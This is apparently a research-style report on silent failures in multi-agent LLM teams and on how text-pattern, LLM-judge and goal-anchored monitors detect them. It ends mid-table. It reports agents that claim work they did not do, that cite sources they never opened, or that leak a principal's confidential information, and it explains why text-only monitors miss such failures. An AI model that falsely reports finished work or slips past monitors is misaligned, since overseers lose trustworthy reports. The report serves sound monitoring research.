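# Silent semantic failures in multi-agent LLM systems, and how well text-pattern, LLM-judge and goal-anchored monitors detect them

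## Agent teams, silent failures and the monitors meant to catch them

In a multi-agent LLM system, or agent team, several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), take assigned roles and exchange messages and results to complete a task. For example, one agent might plan a program, another write the code and a third test it. These teams often fail without any error message. The run ends normally and the text reads well, but the result is wrong. Developers therefore attach monitors, programs that examine a run and raise an alarm when it appears to have failed. Some monitors only search for words such as "error", some are themselves language models, and some compare the run with a stored copy of the customer's request.

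### Agents, traces and handoffs

A language model alone turns text into text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it standing instructions, a running record of the conversation and a way to act on the world, such as a tool that queries a database or sends an email. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MAST taxonomy of failures, defines an agent the same way and counts a run as a failure when the team of agents does not achieve what the task intended.

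Agent teams can be small. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled twelve sample systems of three to six agents each, for jobs such as financial analysis and travel planning. In some teams, the agents take turns in a fixed order. In others, a planning agent divides up the task as it goes, or the agents debate until they agree, so the order of calls can change from one run to the next.

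A trace is the full record of a run: messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. The AI company Anthropic also calls this record a "transcript" or "trajectory", and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If a flight-booking agent tells the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is that the airline's database holds no reservation, the run is a false success.

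A trace holds whatever the developer chose to log. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still in development, specify which fields an agent call's record should have. The operation's name is required. The error type, with values such as "timeout" or "500", is required only if the operation ended in an error, so the field stays empty when a call simply returns the wrong number. The input messages and the agent's instructions are opt-in, so a team could follow the standard and still keep traces that contain neither the conversation nor the task.

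In this report, a handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Some toolkits use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's developer guide *Handoffs*, it means that one agent delegates to another by calling a tool with a name like "transfer_to_refund_agent". The new agent then gets the entire conversation so far, unless the developer filters it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* also describes a main agent that calls a specialist as a helper and stays responsible for the final answer. Both count as handoffs here.

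Many agent teams pass on much less than the whole conversation. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) points out that a downstream agent often works from the documents it receives. A planner can then use a reviewer's finding without repeating the review, but it will have trouble noticing if something was left out. A condition the reviewer set can also reach the planner as background information rather than as a requirement. *BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "broken handoffs" for cases where critical information goes missing, goes to the wrong agent, or arrives and has no effect. Each agent's reply can still look plausible on its own.

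### Is there an error signal, and where is the fault?

An explicit failure produces an error signal, such as an exception, a timeout or an output that the next program cannot parse. A silent failure produces no such signal, so the run appears to have ended normally. *Tools Fail* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) made this distinction early on for the tools that language models call, noting that a tool often returns an error message when it receives bad input, but that most failures of the tool itself are silent. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, takes its criterion for silent failure from that work: the tool raises no exception and its output fits the expected format, but the output is wrong.

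Agents are much less likely to notice a fault when no error message comes with it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models as single agents, not teams, on 24 multi-step tasks, with at most one injected fault per run. Some faults came with an error string, such as a timeout or an unknown argument. Others let the call succeed but corrupted the returned value, for instance by moving a number by 20 to 60 per cent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% somewhat overstates detection, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had worked normally. Adding an instruction to check each result did not improve detection. An agent team that relies on the next agent to spot a bad value has a fairly weak monitor.

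Whether a fault produces an error signal is separate from whether it is lexical or semantic. A lexical fault is in the form of the text, such as a missing bracket, a leftover placeholder or a date in the wrong format. In a semantic failure, the output's meaning is wrong for the task or about the world. A broken format often triggers an error and a wrong meaning often does not, but all four combinations occur, as these invented examples from an invoicing team show.

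| | Fault in the form (lexical) | Fault in the meaning (semantic) |
|---|---|---|
| Error signal (explicit) | The pricing agent's output lacks a closing bracket, and the parser raises an exception | The invoicing agent bills a closed account, and the billing system rejects the request |
| No error signal (silent) | The invoice goes out with "[CUSTOMER NAME]" still in the greeting | The invoice grants a discount that the contract does not allow |

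A simple text search can find the leftover placeholder, even though the failure is silent. The closed account needs no text search because the billing system has already returned an error. Failures like the unauthorised discount are hard for a monitor to detect because they produce neither an error signal nor distinctive wording.

Not all researchers separate explicit from silent failures in the same way, and empty answers are one case where definitions differ. Ma and colleagues' published percentages add up (to within a tenth of a point) only if empty answers count as explicit failures. Under the definition used here, an empty answer is an explicit failure if the next program rejects it and a silent one if the program accepts it and continues.

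Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, uses a broader test, asking whether the error signal ever reached a human in a form they could act on. Wu studies a single personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page into a cache. A language model downstream treated the error text as news and wrote a fluent industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. An error signal existed, but the model turned it into a false story. Wu compares this with what cloud engineers call gray failure, where a component degrades while its detector reports that it is healthy.

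### The 40% discount

A demonstration in *Maat* (Elina, 2026) serves as a running example. Maat is a proprietary program that checks handoffs against a contract. In the demonstration, three agents work in a chain. The intake agent records an order, the pricing agent calculates the price and the invoicing agent issues the invoice. The contract caps discounts at 10%, but the pricing agent applies 40%.

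Suppose, using Elina's percentages and invented sums, that the order comes to €10,000 at list price. The pricing agent passes on a list price of €10,000, a discount of 40% and a total of €6,000. The multiplication is right, and every field the invoicing agent requires is present and of the correct type. So the invoicing agent issues an invoice for €6,000, although the contract price was at least €9,000. The company has undercharged by at least €3,000 without anything in the run crashing.

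A text-pattern monitor raises an alarm when hand-written keywords or regular expressions match the trace. A common pattern, "error|failed|exception", matches any trace that contains one of those words. This run contains none of them, so the monitor raises no alarm. The developer could add the word "discount", but the monitor would then also raise an alarm for every legitimate discount. A rule that fires on any discount above 10% would work, but only because somebody had looked up the limit in the contract and written it into the rule.

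A structural monitor ignores the text of a run and uses measures such as repeated calls, run length, latency or token use. For example, a loop counter might raise an alarm when an agent makes the same call three times in a row. Each agent in the invoicing chain acts once and stops, so the run has the same structure as a correct one.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read the trace and decide whether, or how, the run failed. Without the contract, the judge can redo the multiplication and confirm that it is right, and it may also flag 40% as a large discount. But another customer's contract might allow 40%, and the trace of that customer's order could be the same word for word, with a correct invoice. A judge that has only the trace has no basis for passing one order and failing the other, and a more capable model would not help, since it would read the same text. If the intake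 agent had looked up the contract and the log had kept the result, the judge could compare the two percentages, provided that it noticed them.

The last monitor, Maat, stores the contract from the start. It compares the discount of 40 with the stored maximum of 10 and stops the handoff from pricing to invoicing with the code REQ_DISCOUNT_EXCEEDED. This makes the silent failure explicit before the invoice goes out. The check doesn't use a language model.

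This is a demonstration, not a measured result, and a checker of this kind depends entirely on the rules stored in it. If a clerk enters the limit as 40 instead of 10, the checker will pass the bad invoice every time. It will also pass a false statement that breaks no stored rule. If the customer negotiates a better discount and nobody updates the file, it will block good invoices. In Elina's experiments, 35 of 94 halts were false alarms caused by the checker itself.

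This report uses "goal-anchored monitor" for any monitor that compares a run with a stored statement of the task, the contract or the required end state, even if the original paper calls it something else. Elina calls the stored contract an "anchor". The method in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) signs the user's requirements item by item and checks the final decision against them, while the tools in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) look for contract violations. Su and colleagues keep a graph of the facts that a contract requires and check whether each one reached the agent that needed it. Either code or a language model can make the comparison. An LLM judge with the contract in its prompt is also a goal-anchored monitor, so it matters what the judges in a study were given.

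Developers also use learned text classifiers, statistical models trained on labelled traces to predict failure from the frequencies of words or calls. Such a classifier might well flag the 40% discount if most large discounts in its training data were mistakes, but it would be relying on that correlation rather than on this customer's contract. A tiered monitor runs several monitors in sequence, usually starting with those that need little compute and then running the more demanding ones on some or all of the traces.

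### Scoring a monitor

To score a monitor, researchers need a set of runs already labeled as failed or successful. The labels may come from the end state of the environment, a human reader or another language model, and any mistakes in them carry over into the scores. The invented counts below describe a monitor that examined 1,000 runs, of which 100 had failed.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
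| Run failed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Run succeeded | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are real failures, here 80 of 120, or 67%. The flag rate is the share of all runs that the monitor sends for review, here 12%, and roughly indicates the workload for human reviewers. Some studies also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 94%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that never flagged anything would reach 90% on the same runs.

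Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures the agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the monitor and the true verdicts agree on 94% of runs. The monitor flags 12% of runs and 10% of runs fail, so if the flags fell at random, the two would agree on a failure in 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of runs and on a success in 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 80.4%, and kappa is (94 − 80.4) / (100 − 80.4), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

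The same kappa can occur with different levels of raw agreement. Kraishan compared a human's labels with an LLM's on 92 trials and also found a kappa of 0.69, but the two agreed on only 85.9% of trials. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 55%, which is lower than in the invented table because the two labels were more evenly balanced. Kappa can also differ when raw agreement is the same. Cemri and colleagues report 94% accuracy for their LLM labeller, as in the invented table, but a kappa of 0.77.

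Many monitors give each run a score, and someone has to choose the score above which to raise an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without requiring that choice. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random failure above a random success, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC also applies to the monitor in the table, which gives only yes or no. Given one random failure and one random success, that monitor flags only the failure in 0.80 × 0.956 ≈ 76.4% of pairs. It gives both runs the same verdict in another 22.7%, half of which count, so its AUROC is 0.88.

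### When failures are rare

Precision depends on how common failures are, as well as on the monitor. The invented monitor flags 80% of failed runs and 40 of 900 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. If *p* is the share of runs that fail, then

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*))

The next table keeps the monitor exactly the same and changes only the number of failures in 10,000 runs.

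| Failed runs | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 222 | 42% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 12% | 67% |
| 100 | 80 | 440 | 5.2% | 15% |
| 10 | 8 | 444 | 4.5% | 1.8% |

Recall is 80% and AUROC is 0.88 in every row, but a reviewer has to open six or seven alarms to find one real failure when one run in a hundred fails, and more than fifty when one in a thousand does. Kappa also drops, from 0.69 with 1,000 failures to 0.25 with 100, even though raw agreement rises slightly.

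Agents fail far more often in many research benchmarks than a company would tolerate in a working service. Cemri and colleagues found failure rates between 41% and 86.7% in the seven systems they examined. Because precision depends on the failure rate, a monitor's precision on traces like those is a poor guide to its precision in a service where 1% of runs fail. Readers can estimate the precision in that service if the study also reports the false-alarm rate.

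A high failure rate can also make a useless monitor's precision look good. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a lightweight monitor that withholds an answer when the run shows signs of trouble. It withheld 186 answers, and a control run without the monitor got 100 of those tasks wrong, which gives a precision of 0.54. This was worse than chance, because the control was wrong on 70% of tasks overall, so choosing 186 tasks at random would have turned up about 130 wrong answers. Part of the shortfall may be noise, since two identical runs of one of the models disagreed on about 15% of the labels.

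## What hand-coded traces show about how agent teams fail

Most later work on how agent teams fail starts from MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues built by having people read traces. It lists 14 ways a run can go wrong, from repeating a finished step to approving a faulty result. Because these categories come from real runs, they make a useful checklist for choosing a monitor. The percentages reported for them should be read more cautiously, because they depend on which systems the researchers sampled and because a language model did most of the labelling.

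### From 150 traces to 14 failure modes

The work began with 150 traces from five open-source frameworks. MetaGPT, ChatDev and HyperAgent imitate teams of software engineers. AG2 is a general toolkit for conversations between agents, used here to solve maths problems. AppWorld simulates everyday services such as email and a music player, and the researchers gave each service its own agent under a shared supervisor.

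Six experts read the traces using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without hypotheses. They label what they see with short descriptive codes, compare each new observation with earlier ones, merge codes that describe the same thing, and stop when further traces yield nothing new. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent a little over 20 hours on them. If the experts divided the traces evenly, they spent roughly 50 minutes on each, so they probably skimmed a good deal.

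Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the codes in the same way. In each of three rounds, they independently labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, adding, merging or dropping modes. Cohen's kappa reached 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but the annotators had just spent about ten hours settling their differences, and each round covered only five traces. In a harder test, human annotators labelled traces from OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems not used to build the taxonomy, on new benchmarks. They reached a kappa of 0.79 without changing the definitions.

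Cemri and colleagues then gave OpenAI's o1 model the final definitions and some human-labelled examples, and had it label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its labels agreed fairly well with the experts'. A trace can receive several labels. The shares below come from the current revision of the paper.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | 1.1 Disobey task specification | The agents violate a stated requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
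| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role, for instance by acting as another agent | 1.5% |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | The agents needlessly redo steps they have already completed | 15.7% |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and returns to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
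| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason, possibly losing progress | 2.2% |
| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task's objective | 7.4% |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent does not pass on information that could affect another agent's decision | 0.85% |
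| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
| | 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or met the objective | 6.2% |
| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | The agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
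| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | The agents check the result but do not validate it adequately | 9.1% |

An AG2 run shows task derailment. The problem said that John takes $10,000 to market and asked how much he spends on goats and cows. The agents correctly calculated $4,500, but then worked out how much he had left and answered $5,500. An AppWorld run shows a failure to ask for clarification. The Spotify agent asked for an access token, and the supervisor looked for it among the account passwords.

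A MAST failure mode can fit an example only loosely. During a bug fix, HyperAgent's editing agent reported that it had changed a function, but a later test failed because the change was not there. Cemri and colleagues use this case to illustrate premature termination. MAST has no mode for an agent that falsely reports finished work, which is the core of a false success, so the table doesn't directly give the number of false successes.

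### What the shares measure

The 14 percentages add up to 100 (apart from rounding), so each is a share of all labels, not of runs. The share of runs with a given failure can be much higher. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of labels overall, but the labeller found it in 96 of the 100 ChatDev runs in one batch.

The shares also changed between revisions of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes MAST's three categories at 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, for a dataset of just over 200 traces, and calls the first category "Specification Issues". These figures apparently come from an earlier revision. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports shares for its own agents that match MAST's almost digit for digit. They look more like numbers copied from MAST's diagram than an independent result, so they should not count as a replication.

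The mix of systems matters more, because ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 supplied 83% of the 1,642 traces, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supplied 30 each. The "typical" failure profile therefore mostly describes two simulated software companies and a maths conversation. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, which were all several generations old by October 2026. The shares also reflect how o1 tends to label traces, since it assigned most of the labels. Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated labeller may confuse modes with similar symptoms, and some pairs of modes in their data correlate at up to 0.63.

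The failure modes are still real, since the experts saw them in actual traces and the annotators could recognise them in systems they had not studied before. But the 23.5% share for verification failures may not hold in another service, so it is a poor basis for a monitoring budget.

### The phone agent and the chess program

Cemri and colleagues illustrate information withholding with an AppWorld run in which the agents have to log in to a phone service. The supervisor holds the user's credentials, and the phone agent has the service's documentation, which includes the username format the login function expects. Together they have everything they need, but the phone agent does not mention the format, the supervisor does not ask about it, and the logins fail repeatedly until the task fails.

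A coder could just as well blame the supervisor for failing to ask. Or the phone agent may have stated the format, and the supervisor may have ignored it (mode 2.5) or read it and then lost it from its context (mode 1.4). Each failure needs a different repair. To choose between them, the coder has to know what the phone agent had read and what it sent, which a log of only the failed login calls would not show.

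The chess program comes from ChatDev, where agents play the CEO, CTO, programmer, reviewer and tester of a small company. Asked for a chess game, they design, code, review and test it. The program compiles and passes the review, but it has bugs that make it unusable when someone tries to play, because no agent has checked it against the rules of chess. The annotators recorded this as incomplete verification.

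In the traces, agents told to check thoroughly often looked only at whether the code compiled or whether any "TODO" comments remained. Adding a check against the task's objective helped ChatDev, but most of its programs still failed.

MetaGPT also had trouble with chess. Its code computed legal moves for pawns but had only a placeholder comment for the other pieces. The agents wrote tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king, but the tests that the paper reproduces only check that the program accepts a legal move. A program that let every piece move anywhere could pass them. The annotators labeled this "incorrect verification" and a violation of the task specification. It differs only slightly from ChatDev's incomplete verification, since in both cases the agents did some checking but did not properly test the rules of chess.

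### The same model fails differently in different teams

Cemri and colleagues first compared 30 traces from each of the seven frameworks. AppWorld often stopped too early, OpenManus tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent both repeated steps and approved wrong results. But the frameworks had different tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from team design and how much from task difficulty.

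In a better comparison, ChatDev and MetaGPT ran the same 100 programming tasks with the same model, GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures in system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. The researchers suggest that MetaGPT's agents stick to their tasks because their prompts contain standard operating procedures, and that ChatDev has fewer verification failures because it has separate phases for review and testing. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing either feature.

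The contrast is sharper with two open-weight models. The table shows how many of the 100 runs in each column had a given mode, according to the labeller. The averages in the last row are calculated from the paper's full counts.

| | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
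| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |
| Failure modes per run, all 14 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 5.8 |

With Qwen, ChatDev's agents almost always failed to stop when they should have, while MetaGPT's agents stopped too early in nearly half of their runs. A developer switching between the frameworks would therefore have to look for nearly opposite faults. With CodeLlama, a much smaller model, most of that contrast disappears because almost everything goes wrong in both frameworks.

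The choice of model can also matter among stronger models. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though both had many verification failures. The effect of the task is harder to isolate. AG2 runs averaged 2.2 labels on school maths, 2.7 on general-knowledge questions and 3.1 on olympiad problems. Cemri and colleagues attribute the differences to difficulty and state that all the runs used GPT-4o. But their list of traces gives mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the school maths and GPT-4o-mini for the general-knowledge questions, so some of the difference may come from the models.

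### Flaws in runs that succeed

A run can receive a MAST label and still succeed. Cemri and colleagues hid the outcomes from the labeller and found labels in both successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. In ChatDev, incorrect verification appeared in 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones.

They also conclude that some failure modes are close to fatal, including unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding, because these two appeared only in failed runs. This conclusion rests on very few runs. The printed percentages are consistent with 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs for MetaGPT. If those are the counts, information withholding occurred in one failed run of each system.

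In a larger comparison, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, an IT automation benchmark in which agents diagnose faults such as outages in a cloud system. Each trace came from a single agent with tools, not a team, so the inter-agent modes here describe how the agent dealt with its tools and its own earlier reasoning.

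The agent's mean recall on the benchmark was 75.5% with Gemini-3-Flash, 28.6% with Kimi-K2 and 12.4% with GPT-OSS-120B. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost conversation history in 24% of its runs and Kimi-K2 in 7%, while Gemini-3-Flash never did. Reasoning–action mismatches appeared in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs and 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs, compared with 31% for Gemini-3-Flash. Kimi-K2 often identified the right next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command.

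Sebin and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B's failures as a cascade, in which a small early mismatch leads to a task violation and then to complete derailment. They may well be right, but counting the failure modes in each run can't establish this, because the counts don't show which mode came first or whether one caused another.

Step repetition, the most frequent failure mode in MAST's table, was harmless in this setting. It occurred in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, and Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less in failed runs than in successful ones. Repetition can be a normal part of investigating an outage, since engineers also query the same metric several times to see whether a repair has worked.

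Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure, and was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. The model tended to find the right signals but stop before confirming them. Yet the same report later lists incorrect verification among the flaws from which an agent can recover. Reasoning–action mismatch has also been classified both ways, and the project's original post by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) lists it as fatal. The division of failure modes into fatal and harmless is evidently not yet stable enough to use in deciding which alarms a monitor may ignore.

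### Failures outside MAST's list

Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and other researchers soon found failures it doesn't cover, including format errors, where the team never delivers a final answer because a reply does not have the required form. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for running many multi-agent methods, found that these made up about 22% of errors on one benchmark and 57% on another when the AgentVerse framework used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. MAST has no separate mode for format errors. They are mostly explicit failures, but anyone who assumes MAST's shares cover all failures will miss them.

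The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, a scheme that divides handoffs more finely. It looks at each message between agents and distinguishes missing data, drifting references, corrupted signals and requests that the receiving agent cannot handle.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studied agents estimating probabilities for market questions, could not match one case cleanly to any single MAST mode. The agents aligned with each other by anchoring on a midpoint, but none had hidden anything or ignored another agent.

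### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

A newer taxonomy covers this kind of agreement. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Of 7,300 tasks, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond one round.

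Language models did most of the coding here. The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination and the use of tools or evidence. A small GPT model then summarised each failed debate and proposed tags, and the finer labels came from these tags. As a check, three annotators each read 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong in their own words before seeing the taxonomy. The taxonomy's detailed labels covered 93.4% of the errors they described.

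Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. The recovery figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that contains an error and ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The comparison with successful debates is more useful. Pitre and colleagues had a model label 500 successful debates without showing it the outcomes, and 91.2% contained at least one error.

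| Share of debates with | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
| Tool or evidence errors | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination failures | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Successful and failed teams made reasoning errors equally often. They differed in whether the group agreed too early or stuck to a wrong view of the question. An agent that started in a correct minority changed the final answer in 5.8% of debates and was overruled in 13.5%. Many of the errors appeared in the second round, just after the agents first read one another's answers.

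MAST's own material includes an example of ignored input. A painter has to paint 12 rooms at seven hours each and has finished five. One agent subtracts the finished rooms twice and answers that 14 hours remain. Another agent correctly answers 49. The first agent reviews that solution with a stated confidence of 10 out of 10 and writes that 49 hours is correct, but still submits 14 as its final answer.

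Increasing the number of agents from three to seven reduced reasoning errors but did not significantly reduce failures, because larger groups more often suppressed a minority that had the right answer. Access to documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts. These results come from open-weight models answering benchmark questions, and Pitre and colleagues note that they do not cover agents that build software or work mainly through shared files.

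### Agents that answer to different people

MAST assumes that everyone in the team wants the same result, but *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) does not. Each agent in the study works for a separate principal (the person or organisation it represents) and keeps its documents, credentials and instructions in a sandbox that the other agents can't see. A buyer's agent might negotiate with a seller's agent, or a lead lawyer's agent might need papers that only a specialist's agent holds.

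More than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios yielded 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting properly towards the agent's principal. The runs used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the failures can't be attributed to outdated models.

Some of the failure modes would be hard to recognise from the final document. The lead agent in an antitrust case wrote that an expert report had not been reviewed because it was "not provided", but another agent listed in the directory had the report, and the lead had never contacted it. In other runs, agents filed their result while a colleague was still preparing an answer. Whether an agent contacted anyone depended largely on whether the task prompt mentioned that a colleague had something useful.

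Shekkizhar and colleagues' findings on verification are starker than MAST's. In the whole collection, they found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. One agent cited "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without having opened any of them, relying instead on what another agent had quoted. Agents did sometimes rerun a calculation, and they responded to checks that the protocol required.

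When agents represent different principals, the same behaviour can be a failure in one run and required in another. MAST counts withholding information as a failure, but a negotiating agent should keep its client's price limit secret. In one dispute over a service outage, two agents agreed on a credit of $24,000 and filed matching records that passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage, and it scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct. An annotator could code that disclosure as a failure only by knowing what the vendor had told its agent to keep secret.

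The researchers tagged the traces partly with automated agents and had people check the consequential tags. They therefore make claims about which failures occur, but don't estimate each failure's share in a way comparable to MAST.

### Following an error from step to step

All of these taxonomies depend on a reader, human or machine, deciding afterwards where a run went wrong. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026; not the Ma and colleagues who built MAESTRO) avoids this by using tasks whose correct intermediate answers are known in advance. The tasks resemble escape rooms, in which a team has to choose the right order of puzzles, read clues among distractions, solve a maths or coding problem, use tools and update the state of the room. Since each step has a known answer, a program can label every action as right or wrong and map the errors to MAST's modes.

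The dataset holds 5,200 traces from five models. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 48.0% of the rooms and GPT-4.1 completed 17.1%. Error rates varied with the ability a step required. The agents averaged 98.8% on the verification step, 65.8% on tool calls and 59.0% on the reasoning step that applies a result to the room. Each model also had its own weakness. DeepSeek-R1 always chose the next puzzle correctly but read clues correctly in only 46.2% of cases, compared with over 97% for the other four models. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong puzzle in about a third of cases.

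The high verification score doesn't necessarily contradict MAST, because the verification step is narrow and part of a fixed workflow. Confirming the state of a puzzle when prompted by the program is much easier for an agent than deciding, unprompted, to test a chess program against the rules.

Because every step had a label, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues could also trace how one error led to another. In the GPT and Claude runs, an agent that misread a clue often caused the next agents to solve the wrong problem, call a tool with wrong values and finally make a wrong update. A coder who looked only at the end of such a run would record a reasoning error in the last step, although the misread clue caused it. The errors in DeepSeek-R1's runs were more scattered.

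The benchmark defines "silent" differently from this report. A wrong action is silent if the team still solved the puzzle and loud if the puzzle failed, whether or not an error message appeared. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of wrong actions were silent by this definition. Choosing the wrong puzzle was always silent, because it disrupted the plan for the room but didn't stop the team from solving the current puzzle. Many of the "loud" errors would count as silent failures in this report, since a wrong update can pass through the system without raising an exception.

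Ma, Hofmann and colleagues also ran 25 detectors on these traces. The best one, trained on labelled actions, reached an AUROC of 0.88, while Gemma 4 language models given no examples reached 0.54 to 0.60. When several errors followed one another, the detectors' recall was up to 12 points higher for the middle errors than for similar errors elsewhere. For the error that started the chain, recall was generally lower, by up to 4 points.

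## Why most of these failures cannot be read off the words

A text-pattern monitor decides whether to raise an alarm from the text alone, so it gives identical texts the same verdict. But a semantic failure is a mismatch between the text and something else, such as the task, another agent's knowledge or the state of a database. The same text can therefore appear in a failed run and a successful one, and the monitor will be wrong about one of them.

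### The same sentence, true and false

In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, Banerjee imagines two customer-service agents that both write "Your refund has been processed." One has issued the refund, but the other never called the refund tool, and the invoice is still open in the billing system. A monitor that reads only the closing message must flag both cases or neither.

Let *s* be the text and *w* everything relevant outside it. The monitor computes its verdict M(*s*) from the text alone, but whether the run failed, F(*s*, *w*), depends on both. If F(*s*, *w*₁) is a failure and F(*s*, *w*₂) is a success, M must be wrong about one of the two runs. This is true of every monitor that receives only *s*, so adding patterns or replacing them with a language model does not help.

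How much this matters in practice depends on what *s* contains. If the log also records tool calls, Banerjee's two runs no longer look alike, because only one has a call to the refund tool. A developer could write a rule that raises an alarm when an agent claims a refund without making that call. The rule would still miss a refund on the wrong invoice, or a call that returned "success" and changed nothing.

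Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test for a refund task that covers more of these cases. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The test also checks the system's records for whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. A confident closing message can't change the result, because the test relies on the task's $100 limit and those records.

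A text pattern can miss a mistake even when the trace contains everything needed to find it. In one of the AG2 runs that Cemri and colleagues reproduce, the agents had to find a forgotten quiz score. The problem listed eight scores, mentioned a ninth and gave the mean as 70. The agents counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130, when the right answer was 60. A list of suspicious words would miss this error because the wrong answer uses the same words as the right one, though a careful reader or a short program that recounted the scores could catch it.

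### What a monitor needs to know for each MAST mode

The table below sorts the 14 MAST modes by what a monitor would have to compare the text with to recognise them. The sorting is this report's own, and other readers might place several modes differently. Shares are of all labels in Cemri and colleagues' dataset.

| Information needed | Failure modes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition or shape of the run | Step repetition (15.7%), conversation reset (2.2%) | 17.9% |
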